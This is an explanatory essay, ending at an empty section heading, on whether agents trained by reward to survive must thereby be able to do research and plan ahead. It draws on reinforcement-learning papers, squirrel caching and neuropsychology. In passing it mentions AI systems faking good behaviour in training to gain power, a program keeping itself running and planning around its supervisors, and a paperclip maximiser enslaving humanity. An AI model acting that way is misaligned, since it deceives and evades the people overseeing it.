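# Whether learning to survive by reward implies the ability to do research and plan ahead

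## What is claimed, and what would count against it?

In research on artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in observations and chooses actions, such as an animal, a robot or a program playing a computer game. Natural selection has produced many species that feed themselves, avoid predators and breed, and programmers have trained software to do the first two in simulated worlds. People disagree about whether an agent that is good at surviving must also be able to do original research and make long-range plans. The dispute draws on animal psychology and neuropsychology as well as machine learning.

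Squirrels show why the question is hard to settle. Those that hide food in many places cannot guard it all, and spreading it thinly takes effort but reduces losses. Rong, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Food Availability and Animal Space Use Both Determine Cache Density*, sampled the stores of Eurasian red squirrels in a Korean pine forest over five years and found that the squirrels carried heavier seeds farther from the trees that bore them. Animals that hoard in this way also remember where they put things, as *Caching for where and what* notes. So a squirrel gets through the winter by storing food well and remembering where it is, without running experiments. One person might take this as proof that survival needs no science, while another might see the hoarding as planning and conclude that the squirrel is already part of the way to doing research.

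### The terms

A reward, in the technical sense, is a number that the agent receives from moment to moment and that measures progress towards a goal. ForageWorld, a simulated landscape that Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built for studying artificial agents, has a simple one. The agent must find cows to eat and lakes to drink from, sleep when tired and keep away from predators. At each time step it receives

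$$R = 0.1 \times \big(1 + \text{sign}(\text{health}-5) + \text{sign}(\text{food}-5) + \text{sign}(\text{drink}-5) + \text{sign}(\text{energy}-5)\big)$$

where "sign" gives +1 above the threshold of 5 (half the maximum) and −1 below it. With all four quantities above half, the agent gets 0.5; if one slips, it gets 0.3. (Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the reward as positive only when all four are above the threshold, but the formula as printed turns negative only once three have fallen below it.) Nothing in it mentions exploring, remembering or planning. ForageWorld is a survival task: a task whose reward depends on staying alive, feeding, avoiding danger or reproducing.

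Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring more reward over time. The first chapter of *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, gives the example of a mobile robot that collects trash. The robot decides whether to enter another room or head back to its charger based on its battery level and how easily it has found the charger in the past.

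Open-ended research means finding out things nobody has told the agent, by posing questions, forming hypotheses, testing them and building on the results. A forester, for example, might wonder why some buried acorns rot. She guesses that depth is the cause, buries batches at several depths, digs them up in spring and uses the results to design next year's trial. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI and the hidden complexity of agency* lists much the same steps for an artificial research assistant, from reading the literature to revising the hypothesis.

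Long-range planning is choosing present actions by working out their consequences many steps ahead, including for needs not yet felt. A hiker who has just eaten a large breakfast and packs food for the evening is planning. A squirrel that buries a nut in October also has food for later, but we can't tell from the burying alone whether it worked anything out. In their textbook, Sutton and Barto tie planning to a model of the environment, called a *world model* here, which is an internal representation that the agent can use to predict what its actions will lead to. They describe methods without such a model, which learn by explicit trial and error, as "almost the opposite of planning". The nearest equivalent to these methods in animal psychology is associative learning, in which an animal learns which events and actions go together with reward without working out consequences.

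### Evolution and learning within one life

People say that reward drives two different processes. In evolution, some individuals leave more surviving offspring than others, and their inherited traits become more common in the next generation. The selection pressure on a trait is the degree to which it increases the number of surviving offspring. In learning within one life, a single animal or program changes its own behaviour after good and bad results. A gazelle calf, another of Sutton and Barto's examples, struggles to its feet minutes after birth and runs at 20 miles an hour half an hour later. Half an hour is too short to learn to run from nothing by trial and error, so evolution must have supplied most of the ability. Practice then makes the calf more efficient.

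The two processes fit one inside the other. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, treat them as nested searches: selection across generations settles what an animal finds rewarding, and the animal learns during its life how to get it. They write the outer search as follows (with the notation slightly simplified):

$$r^{*}=\arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}\,[F(h)]$$

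Here *r* is a candidate reward function, a rule that assigns rewards. *h* is the whole life history of an agent that learns under that rule in a randomly chosen environment, and *F* is fitness, a measure of reproductive success. The best rule need not be the one that rewards fitness itself.

The first experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how an agent's reward can differ from its fitness. An agent lived on a six-by-six grid with two boxes. It could eat only in the time step after it opened a closed box, and its fitness was the amount it ate. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions in a nearly exhaustive search, and the best one rewarded opening boxes as well as eating. Agents with this reward function spent half their lives opening empty boxes, so they had already learned their way around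 when food appeared. They ate more over their lives than agents rewarded only for eating. Selection based only on food eaten can therefore favour something resembling curiosity, although opening boxes is much simpler than forming hypotheses.

Machine-learning engineers use the same nesting. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes algorithms whose outer loop adjusts an agent's starting settings. These algorithms discard what the agent learned in the inner loop and keep only information about how its starting settings affected its performance. Artificial agents need not work this way, and *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models populations that inherit acquired improvements. Evolution and learning may not be fully separate in animals either. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary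 Light* (2025), Hamidi and Deacon argue that selection could also operate among patterns of activity inside one brain, though they admit that the mechanisms are hypothetical.

The distinction matters because "it learned to survive by reward" can describe either process. A squirrel's success is largely evidence about what natural selection produces, while a trained program's success is evidence about what its training produces, so reasoning from one to the other requires a further argument. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, uses such an evolutionary analogy but acknowledges the difficulty that evolution selects genomes that build brains that learn values, rather than selecting values directly.

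### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the case for the inference runs:

1. The agent succeeds at survival tasks.
2. Success at survival tasks requires planning and the ability to discover new things (the *demand premise*).
3. Abilities acquired for survival can be applied to any other subject (the *transfer premise*).
4. So the agent can do open-ended research and make long-range plans.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) includes a strong version of the demand premise in its wider hypothesis that maximising reward suffices for intelligence and its associated abilities. The paper claims that in a complex enough world, "any behaviour that maximises reward must necessarily exhibit those abilities". Its example is a squirrel, and the abilities it says the animal "presumably" needs are perception, knowledge, motor control, planning, memory and the social skill to bluff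 about where its nuts are, but not research.

The argument does not prove its conclusion if it uses "discover" in a weak sense in step 2 and a strong sense in step 4. In the weak sense, a squirrel that digs and finds a nut has discovered something. This makes the demand premise easy to accept, but the transfer premise then requires generalizing from digging up nuts to designing experiments. If "discover" already means forming and testing hypotheses, the transfer premise requires much less generalization, but the demand premise becomes doubtful.

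The animal objection is that squirrels, and nearly every other species, survive without doing science. It is usually raised against the demand premise, on the grounds that survival does not require the ability to do research if animals get by without it. Associative learning and inherited habits might be enough. How far associative learning can go is disputed. *The close link between artificial intelligence and associative learning in pigeons* (2025) reports a complaint by Johan Lind, a biologist at Stockholm University, that biologists largely dismiss associative learning as too simple to produce complex behaviour in animals, while it is praised for producing humanlike behaviour in computers.

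A defender can answer that squirrels do plan and discover, but only about nuts. This keeps the demand premise but gives up the transfer premise, because the squirrel now has the abilities and cannot apply them elsewhere. To keep both premises, the defender must say that the squirrel does not really succeed in the relevant sense, or that it could do research but never has. The last answer sounds desperate, but it points to a gap in the objection. Squirrels might not run experiments because they lack the motive, the hands or the lifespan rather than the ability. In discussing what a machine could learn from recordings, Silver and colleagues remark that data on squirrels collecting nuts would be unlikely to show all the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester. This too concerns only what squirrels do. To establish that they cannot do research, somebody would have to test them in situations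 where it would benefit them.

### Four meanings of "implies"

On the *universal reading*, every agent that succeeds at survival tasks can also do research and plan ahead. One agent that clearly succeeds at these tasks and clearly lacks one of the abilities is enough to refute the reading for that ability. If squirrels cannot do research, for example, the universal reading is false for research, even if many crows can do it. It might still hold for planning, which is a reason to consider the two abilities separately.

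The *near-optimal reading* covers only agents that collect almost as much reward as any agent with the same body and resources could. The sentence from Silver and colleagues is closest to this reading, since it concerns behaviour that maximises reward. An ordinary squirrel is not a counterexample, because it may do much worse than the best possible squirrel. A critic would need a near-optimal agent that lacks the ability, or a proof that some way of behaving earns nearly the maximum reward without it. This is easy in small worlds. Sutton and Barto point out that an agent's whole way of behaving may be a lookup table, and in a simple enough world a table with the right move for every situation would be optimal with no planning when the agent acts. The near-optimal reading therefore depends on how rich the world is, and its defenders have to say in advance how rich it must be and how close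 to the maximum reward an agent must come. Otherwise they can dismiss any counterexample by saying that the world is too simple or the agent not good enough.

Someone who says only that successful agents *tend* to have the ability is making a statistical claim, which one squirrel that survives without the ability does not refute. Evidence against this *tendency reading* would be a large sample in which agents that survive better are no more likely to plan or do research than agents that survive worse. Animals make an awkward sample because every living species has survived so far, so a comparison among them contains no outright failures. Related species are also not independent cases, since ten species of squirrel inherited much of what they can do from the same ancestors. An experimenter can train hundreds of software agents and keep the failures in the sample, but the agents will all share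 the designer's choices, so they will not be fully independent either.

The *small-change reading* is that agents that have learned to survive by reward need only a small change to be able to do research and plan ahead, perhaps somewhat more training or a larger brain. This could be true even if no animal has ever done any science. To refute it, a critic must show that the change is large on an agreed measure, such as generations of selection, amount of extra training or number of new components, since "small" is undefined without one. It would be good evidence against the reading if many modest modifications were tried and all failed.

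The choice among these readings affects how people should judge dangerous AI. *We need a field of reward function design*, a post on the Alignment Forum, treats agents trained by reinforcement learning as a possible path to artificial general intelligence, meaning software that can reach many different goals in many settings, including unfamiliar ones. A developer might see such a program keep itself running and supplied with resources. If the ability to survive implies the ability to do research and plan, the developer already has grounds to treat the program as able to invent things and to plan around the people supervising it. If it doesn't, each ability needs its own test, because a program that is good at staying switched on may be unable to do research. A fairly reliable tendency, rather than a universal link, would be enough to justify caution, since the developer has to decide before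 anyone has proof.

### What a dissociation can show

Neuropsychologists have long studied dissociations, cases in which one ability is present and another is absent. In *Double Dissociation* (2010), Martin Davies gives the example of HM, a patient who had parts of both temporal lobes surgically removed. HM could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards, but he could not commit new events to long-term memory. Psychologists of the 1960s could explain this with a single-chain model, in which long-term memory needs everything that short-term memory needs and something more. On that model, the condition of another patient, KF, should have been impossible. After a severe head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits, yet he learned new material at a normal level. HM and KF together form a double dissociation, in which each ability is found without the other.

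A squirrel can survive but cannot do research, which is a one-way dissociation. This refutes the universal reading, even without a case of something that can do research but cannot survive. It does not show that survival and research draw on different abilities. Davies repeats an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice, in which a patient can read common words but not rare ones. Nobody infers two reading systems from this, because rare words are harder. Research may likewise be a harder use of the same abilities that squirrels use to find nuts, and squirrels may have too little of them. If so, the dissociation would not count against the small-change reading.

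The opposite case would be an agent that does research but cannot keep itself alive. A clear example would count against the idea that research requires everything survival does and more. The computer scientist Hans Moravec, quoted in The Transmitter, observed almost forty years ago that it is easier to get a computer to perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at checkers than to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is only a hint that such an agent is possible, because checkers is not research.

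Shallice also showed that a double dissociation can be spurious, appearing even when a single system performs both tasks. Suppose performance on one task stays high under mild damage but drops sharply under severe damage, while performance on the other declines steadily. A mildly damaged patient will then do better on the first task than on the second, and a severely damaged patient will do the reverse, even though the second patient is worse at both tasks. Ruling this out requires each patient to do better than the other on one task. Here, the squirrel would have to be better than the research program at staying alive, and the program better than the squirrel at research.

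Davies argues that even a sound double dissociation is evidence for the best available explanation, not proof of separate mechanisms. The method also assumes that all healthy people share one mental architecture, from which an injury removes parts. A squirrel and a computer program share no such architecture, so a double dissociation between them would show that each ability can occur without the other, but not how often they occur together. *Quantifying dissociations in neuropsychological research* (2003) explains that judging whether two measures dissociate in an interesting way requires knowing how well one predicts the other. A few exceptions in both directions can coexist with a strong correlation, so the tendency reading could still be true even if a double dissociation had refuted the universal one.

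## Does maximising reward bring every ability the world demands?

The best-known defence of the demand premise is the reward-is-enough hypothesis. Silver and colleagues claim that one can explain intelligence, and the abilities that go with it, as "subserving the maximisation of reward", which means that they help an agent get as much reward as it can. On their view, an agent whose only reward is food, or a clean kitchen, would also learn to see, remember and deal with others, because it could not collect much reward otherwise. This claim is much stronger than the true but uninteresting one that an agent can learn a behaviour when rewarded for that behaviour directly. A program can learn to label photographs if an engineer rewards it for each correct label, and the same method works in principle for any behaviour that somebody can score.

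### Simple rewards in a complicated world

Silver and colleagues argue that a squirrel rewarded simply for keeping its hunger low needs great skill in handling nuts. Nuts come in many sizes and shapes and lie on branches, under leaves and in soil. Wind, rain and snow get in the way, and the squirrel itself ages and gets hurt. They add that the skill would be much the same if the reward were survival time, absence of pain or number of offspring, and conclude that the choice of reward may matter little as long as the world is rich enough. They also argue that rich worlds require learning. An early human might be born in the Arctic or Africa, face polar bears or lions, and build with ice or mud. No brain could hold the knowledge for every such life at birth, so a successful one has to learn what its own life requires.

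Silver and colleagues' boldest example is an agent that receives +1 for each round pebble it collects. It first needs to recognise pebbles and pick them up. To collect more, it may need to find beaches, understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry new pebbles, invent technologies for collecting them and build a corporation. This example extends the argument to research, since the abilities they list for the squirrel fall well short of inventing technology. Yet collecting pebbles is no harder than collecting nuts. They imagine the pebble collector improving without any obvious limit, and by the same reasoning a squirrel with no limits would also build a corporation to collect nuts.

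In the formal part of the paper, Silver and colleagues allow for limits like those of a real squirrel. They define an agent as having limited capacity, such as a fixed number of neurons, and as acting in real time, so a lion may attack while the agent is still deciding whether to run. The most reward a squirrel can collect is therefore the most that anything with a squirrel's brain and body can collect, and collecting that much might require no technology.

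They also apply the argument to general intelligence. Researchers often measure it by testing an agent in many separate environments, but Silver and colleagues think a single rich environment could be enough to produce it. An animal already has to forage, fight and flee in one life. An artificial agent whose only goal was to survive, or to keep its battery charged, might need to achieve an equally wide variety of subgoals, so they infer that maximising its reward should yield artificial general intelligence. The weakness is that foraging, fighting and fleeing, though different from one another, are all things the animal's ancestors had to do. Inferring from survival that an agent could also do chemistry requires the transfer premise as well.

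According to the hypothesis, if an agent can keep adjusting its behaviour to improve its total reward, then abilities "repeatedly demanded by its environment must ultimately be produced". An environment demands an ability, in this sense, if agents without it collect less reward. The demand has to be repeated because trial and error can't improve a behaviour that is rewarded only once in a lifetime. Silver and colleagues offer no theoretical guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. They say that the speed and extent of learning depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and the algorithm's built-in assumptions, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They conjecture that powerful agents in complex worlds will become intelligent in practice.

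The paper's evidence for the conjecture comes mostly from games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go from a reward that was 0 until the end of the game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. It discovered new opening sequences and learned to balance influence against territory, although nobody rewarded either. The same algorithm learned about king safety when it played chess. These results fit the condition well, since Go and chess call for these abilities in every game. They include no ability that the game did not call for.

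Whether the hypothesis covers research therefore depends on whether research repeatedly helps an animal survive. Silver and colleagues' example of physical experimentation is hitting a nut with a rock to see if it breaks, which could benefit an animal every day. A forester's trial of planting depths takes a year to give its first result, and nothing in the squirrel's life rewards anything like it.

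### Surviving on less than the maximum

The hypothesis is about agents that maximise reward, or at least come close, whereas the inference to research and planning starts from agents that merely succeed. The difference is easy to write down. For some ability, let $V_1$ be the most reward that an agent can collect with the ability, after paying what the ability costs, and $V_0$ the most that it can collect without it. Let $s$ be the least that it needs to stay alive and breed. Maximising reward requires the ability if $V_1 > V_0$, but surviving requires it only if $V_0 < s$. In between are the cases where

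$$s \le V_0 < V_1$$

and an animal without the ability gets by while leaving reward uncollected.

A defender can reply that even if animals can survive without the ability, rivals that have it may leave more offspring, and their descendants will then eventually replace the others. This is true only if the necessary mutations occur and the ability is worth the resources it uses. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, gives the example of web-building spiders, which see poorly but are very sensitive to touch and vibration. Better eyesight would in theory bring a spider more prey, but good eyes take a lot of resources to maintain for an animal that sits in a web.

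An invented example shows how cost and benefit trade off. Suppose that two kinds of animal live in a forest. The first follows a habit and collects 95 units of food in an ordinary season, but 40 fewer in a season with novel conditions, such as a flood that has moved the nuts. The second plans. It collects 100 units in every season and spends 8 of them on its larger brain, leaving 92. If *p* is the share of seasons that are novel, the planner does better on average when

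$$100 - 8 > 95 - 40p, \quad \text{that is, when } p > \frac{3}{40} = 7.5\%.$$

If the brain cost is $c$ instead of 8, the threshold is $(c-5)/40$, so each unit increase in $c$ raises the threshold by 2.5 percentage points.

| Brain cost (units) | Planner's food after the cost | Planner wins if the share of novel seasons is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 0% |
| 8 | 92 | 7.5% |
| 10 | 90 | 12.5% |
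| 15 | 85 | 25% |
| 25 | 75 | 50% |
| 45 | 55 | 100% (it never wins) |

If the brain uses less than 5 units, the planner wins even in a forest where nothing new ever happens. At 45 units or more, it never wins, even if every season is novel.

Now suppose an animal needs 50 units of food to survive a season, and a fifth of the seasons are novel. The planner averages 92 units and the habit-follower 87, so an agent that maximised food would plan. But the habit-follower never gets less than 55 units, so it survives every season and collects almost 95% of what the planner does. It does this without being able to plan, so its survival is not proof of that ability.

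If the requirement rises to 60 units, habit-followers starve in their first novel season, so an animal needs to plan to live long. This is true even if only 5% of seasons are novel and the habit-follower averages more food than the planner (93 units against 92). A defender could fairly object that average food was the wrong reward and that the reward should have counted staying alive. The example also leaves out substitutes for planning that use less food. A third animal might have two habits and a rule for switching between them, which uses 1 unit of food and cuts its loss in a novel season from 40 units to 10. This animal does better than the planner unless more than 20% of seasons are novel, even though the planner and the forest are the same as before.

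Even if planning helps a squirrel, something that takes fewer resources might help it nearly as much, which is a serious difficulty for the demand premise. Theorists have tried to rule out such substitutes for a world model by proving what any sufficiently capable agent must contain. The difficulty is probably greater for research, which takes more resources than planning a route and usually takes longer to bring any benefit.

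### Is the hypothesis circular?

Herbert Roitblat, in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, accuses Silver and colleagues of arguing in a circle. They understand intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximisation of reward. He compares this to the student in Molière who explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing virtue. He also thinks that such an explanation would fit anything an animal does, because one can always suppose that there was some reward for it, much as Voltaire's Dr Pangloss supposes that noses exist to hold up spectacles. For example, it would fit squirrels whether or not they plan, since one could suppose that life in the forest required planning or that it didn't.

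Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the demand for an ability before they look at behaviour. In the invented forest, they can calculate in advance that planning beats habit above 7.5% and loses below it. They could build simulated forests on both sides of the threshold, train agents in all of them with the same food reward, and then test for planning by blocking familiar routes. If planners turned up as often below the threshold as above it, that would count against the hypothesis. The hypothesis is therefore testable, but Silver and colleagues make no such calculation for real squirrels, and their list of the abilities that a squirrel "presumably" needs is open to Roitblat's complaint.

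Roitblat also objects that reward can select among available options but can't create them. A mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a representation of the board and a method for searching through moves, and had it play against itself. It never had to learn that it was playing a game, or that it couldn't stack the Go stones in piles. Roitblat sees no evidence that it could learn Monopoly, and he argues that a general intelligence would have to invent its own way of representing a problem.

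AlphaZero is also a partial answer to him. Its designers supplied every legal move, and it still found new openings. A scientist too has only a fixed stock of muscle movements, and every experiment is some sequence of them, so a fixed list of actions doesn't rule out discovery. But with only 10 actions, there are 10²⁰ different sequences of 20 steps, and hardly any of them will be a useful experiment. Something has to narrow the search, whether evolution, a designer or earlier learning. This answer shows that discovery by reward is possible but not how long it would take, which Silver and colleagues also decline to guarantee.

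### Can one number stand for several goals?

A squirrel has to eat, drink, mate and avoid hawks, and the hypothesis assumes that a single number can represent all of this. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that it often can't. The usual way to combine several goals is a weighted sum, which rules out some compromises. For example, three feeding places might score 10 for food and 0 for safety, 0 for food and 10 for safety, and 4 for both. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme places scores at least 5 and the balanced one scores 4. An animal that needs at least 3 of each but maximises the weighted sum would never choose the only place that meets its needs.

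This problem has a fairly simple solution, which is not to use a weighted sum. A reward that pays only when food and safety are both at least 3 picks out the balanced place. The ForageWorld formula, with its thresholds for health, food, drink and energy, is a single number of roughly this kind. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when one number is enough. They treat a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories, and among gambles over histories, and they prove that a reward can represent the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

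- For any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Preferences never run in a circle.
- Mixing the same third option into both sides of a choice, with the same probability, does not reverse the preference.
- If A is at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Putting the same experience at the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that experience.

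The value *u* of a history that starts with experience *t* and continues as *h* is then

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where *r* is the reward and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, is the factor in the last condition. An animal that refused to trade any risk of death for any amount of food would break the fourth condition. It would also never leave its nest, so real animals are unlikely to be like that.

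So a single reward can express more than Vamplew and colleagues suggest, though the theorem doesn't address whether pursuing reward makes an agent intelligent. They also make an argument more relevant to general intelligence, that an agent that has only ever seen one combined number has no basis for adapting if its priorities change, whereas one that has tracked food and safety separately can switch almost at once. They concede that an agent might develop separate internal rewards by itself, as animals evolved tastes for particular nutrients, but consider it more practical for engineers to build them in. They also concede that a single reward is enough for knowledge, learning and imitation, so their disagreement with Silver and colleagues is largely about how to build a good and safe agent. When they liken the pebble collector to the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence that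 enslaves humanity to make paperclips, they assume that a simple reward could accompany very great abilities.

### Invention and the inventor's reward

Glukhov, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, illustrates the difference between optimisation and invention with two ways to protect a message from noise. The first is to repeat the message *N* times. Each repetition makes errors rarer but uses more resources, so some value of *N* is best. The second is a block code, which adds a short summary to each block of data and lets the receiver repair a damaged block using few extra resources. Adjusting *N* will never turn the first method into the second. Glukhov concludes that no agent trained on a single reward, however complex, could invent block codes.

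That doesn't follow. A search that varies only *N* can find only values of *N*, but an agent that could try any rule for turning messages into signals could try block codes, which would earn it more reward. It might never find one, though, which is the same problem as with the 10²⁰ sequences.

His argument about innovators is much better. He thinks the typical innovator can expect a negligible or even slightly negative reward, because the rest of society gets most of the benefit. If so, an agent that maximised its own reward might avoid research even if it were good at it. Planning has less of this problem, since a squirrel that plans for winter can eat the nuts itself. This is a reason to expect survival to favour planning more than research.

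A defender's best answer is that what an agent finds rewarding can differ from what benefits it. The simulated agents of Singh and colleagues spent half their lives opening empty boxes because selection had favoured a reward for opening boxes. An innovator's curiosity could have a similar origin, and Silver and colleagues note that an agent's internal reward may differ from the goal it serves. But selection can spread curiosity only if it benefits the curious or their relatives often enough. It did in a simulated world with two boxes. Humans learn from one another, so the benefits of a discovery may be shared differently among them than among squirrels. Neither case shows that selection in a forest would favour curiosity strong enough to produce research.

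### One reward or several?

In the blog post *Reward Is Not Enough*, Steven Byrnes (2021) complains that Silver and colleagues don't clearly separate evolution from learning within one life. If maximising reward means leaving more descendants over many generations, he finds their claim trivial, since evolution obviously produced perception and language. If it means learning from a single reward signal during one life, he thinks the claim is mostly false of animals.

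Byrnes asks how one would design a bird that learns to sing. Rewarding it for singing well improves its song, but a bad singer will find practice unrewarding and go foraging instead, although it needs practice most. Rewarding practice more when the song is worse gets the bird to practise but gives it no reason to improve. Rewarding improvement fails too, because a slow learner would give up. According to Byrnes, evolution solved this by sending different signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the song gets more reward for better singing, and the part that controls how the bird spends its day gets more for practising when the song is bad.

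He also imagines a camper named Ned, whose whole brain adjusts after any bad experience to make that experience less likely. Ned hears scuttling, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. The adjustment makes him less keen on camping, which is sensible, but also less likely to open his eyes when he hears scuttling and less likely to recognise a spider. An accurate picture of the world therefore has to come at least partly from another source, such as predicting what one will see next and correcting the errors.

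Byrnes anticipates the reply that a system with several learning parts is still a reinforcement learner, just a more sophisticated one. He says he didn't get that impression from the paper, but Silver and colleagues do allow an agent to use signals other than reward and to learn by predicting its observations. The reply seems sound, but it weakens the inference from survival to research and planning. If reward sets the goal while other mechanisms do much of the learning, two agents that are equally good at finding food may differ greatly in what else they could learn, and one would have to examine those mechanisms to know.

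### The squirrel and the semiconductor

Silver and Sutton have since turned the hypothesis into a programme for AI. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman capabilities by learning mostly from experience, whereas large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn mainly from text that humans have written. They argue that progress from human data alone is slowing, as TechTalks reported in *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). Sutton presented the ideas again in a conference talk in Edmonton, which Amii recorded as *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025). Silver left Google DeepMind to found a company called Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI* (2026). The essay is a forecast by two people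 with a long record in the field, and it does not show that the abilities will appear.

In the 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel told Sutton that we need to explain what makes humans special, since no animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors. Sutton considered the opposite obvious. He said of understanding human intelligence, "If we understood a squirrel, I think we'd be almost all the way there," and called language a small veneer on the surface.

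The two claims are compatible. Patel's is about what animals do, and it counts against the universal reading, on which every successful survivor can do research. Sutton's is about what scientists would need to understand, so it is closer to the small-change reading. A full account of the squirrel's brain might well contain most of what is needed to explain the human brain, even though squirrels cannot make semiconductors. But Sutton did not say how much "almost" leaves out, and a change that adds little to the explanation could still be one that evolution very rarely makes. When Patel brought up skills such as seal hunting, which people learn by copying their elders, Sutton agreed that this may distinguish humans from many animals and again called it a small thing on top of trial-and-error learning.

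Some of Sutton's other answers support the inference less than one might expect. Patel asked how an agent could learn to build a company when the reward is ten years away. Sutton pointed to temporal-difference learning, in which the agent learns to predict the eventual outcome and treats any rise in the prediction as a reward. When a chess program captures a piece, its predicted chance of winning rises, and that rise reinforces the move at once. An agent can pursue a distant goal this way without working out the consequences of its actions, so a long delay before the reward doesn't by itself require long-range planning. But the agent needs relevant experience to learn these predictions. A chess program can draw on many earlier games, while somebody founding a first company can't, so a planner would have the same advantage there as in the forest's novel seasons.

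Sutton also told Patel that an agent learns its model of the world from seeing what follows its actions, not from reward. He would also add a reward for understanding the environment better. Both remarks fit Byrnes's picture of several learning signals, but they fit poorly with the pebble collector, which is supposed to develop new technology with pebbles as its only reward.

Sutton's most damaging remark was about transfer. *Reward is enough*, which he co-wrote, needs agents that carry what they learn into new situations, and in 2025 he said that no existing method was good at this. When Patel asked whether reinforcement learning had ever shown the level of transfer that a general agent would need, Sutton answered, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." When a trained network does apply what it has learned well in new situations, he credited researchers who had tried different designs until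 one worked. Patel objected that language models had gone from failing at basic arithmetic to solving Olympiad problems. Sutton replied that nobody really knows what those models had already seen in training, and that finding a problem's only solution isn't generalisation. Even if he was too hard on language models, he offered no example of another method that transfers well.

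## Must a successful agent contain a model of its world?

In the invented forest, an animal that switched between two habits could do better than one that planned. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that agents can produce all intelligent behaviour by sensing and acting, without an internal picture of their surroundings. If he was right, success at survival tasks is weak evidence of planning, which needs a world model. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues set out to prove him wrong about agents that can reach many different goals on request.

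### Agents that take requests

The theorem concerns a world with a finite number of states. A state might specify where a squirrel is and whether it is holding a nut. At each step the agent sees the state exactly and picks one of at least two actions. The probability $P_{ss'}(a)$ that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other by some series of actions. Taken strictly, this rules out death, since no action can bring a dead squirrel back to life.

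The agent receives goals instead of rewards. The simplest goal is a state to reach now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can form a chain, which the agent must complete in order, and the number of goals in the chain is its depth, *n*. Chains can also be joined by "or", and the longest one sets the depth of the whole goal. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, through a fixed series of steps that all have to work, or find an engineer and report the fault. If the repair takes 12 steps, the whole goal has depth 12.

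The theorem doesn't require perfection. An agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to depth *n*,

$$P(\text{agent succeeds}) \ge (1-\delta)\times P(\text{best possible agent succeeds})$$

With $\delta$ = 0.1, an agent must succeed at least 54% of the time at a task where the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time. This condition applies only to behaviour, however engineers built or trained the agent. Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices can work out every $P_{ss'}(a)$ to within a known error.

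### How choices reveal predictions

The proof gives a procedure for doing this. Suppose that digging at a certain tree turns up a nut with probability 0.3. An observer gives the agent the goal of either moving left first, then digging at the tree ten times and finding at most *k* nuts, or moving right first, then digging there ten times and finding more than *k*. This goal has depth 21, because the first move is one link and each dig adds two (getting to the tree and digging, then getting the required result).

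The observer repeats the request with *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Finding more than zero nuts is easy, so a good agent starts by moving right. The chance of finding at most two nuts is 38%, and the chance of finding at most three is 65%, so the best agent switches to moving left at *k* = 3. The observer divides 3 by 10 and gets 0.3.

An agent that acted as if the probability were 0.5 would still move right when *k* = 4. It would then succeed 15% of the time, compared with 85% if it moved left, so its failure rate for that goal would be 82%. An agent with a low failure rate therefore can't be far wrong about the tree's probability. The agent doesn't need to be able to state the probability, and the observer never looks inside the agent.

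For a true probability *p* and an estimate $\hat p$, the error bound is

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

| Goal depth *n* | Permitted failure rate | True probability | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.53 |
| 21 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 201 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.053 |
| 201 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 1,801 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.053 |
| 201 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.010 |

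At depth 3 the bound is useless, since a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. At depth 201 the error is ten times smaller. Even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must contain an accurate model if it can do this for deep enough goals. But in the last row the error is as large as the probability itself, so the agent could treat a one-in-a-hundred event as if it never happened. Richens and colleagues accept that agents may not need to learn such rare transitions, but in a forest these could include the floods that make planning worthwhile.

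Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. However, the researchers had built these agents with an explicit world model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but it is no evidence that agents built without one acquire one.

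### Why one goal is not enough

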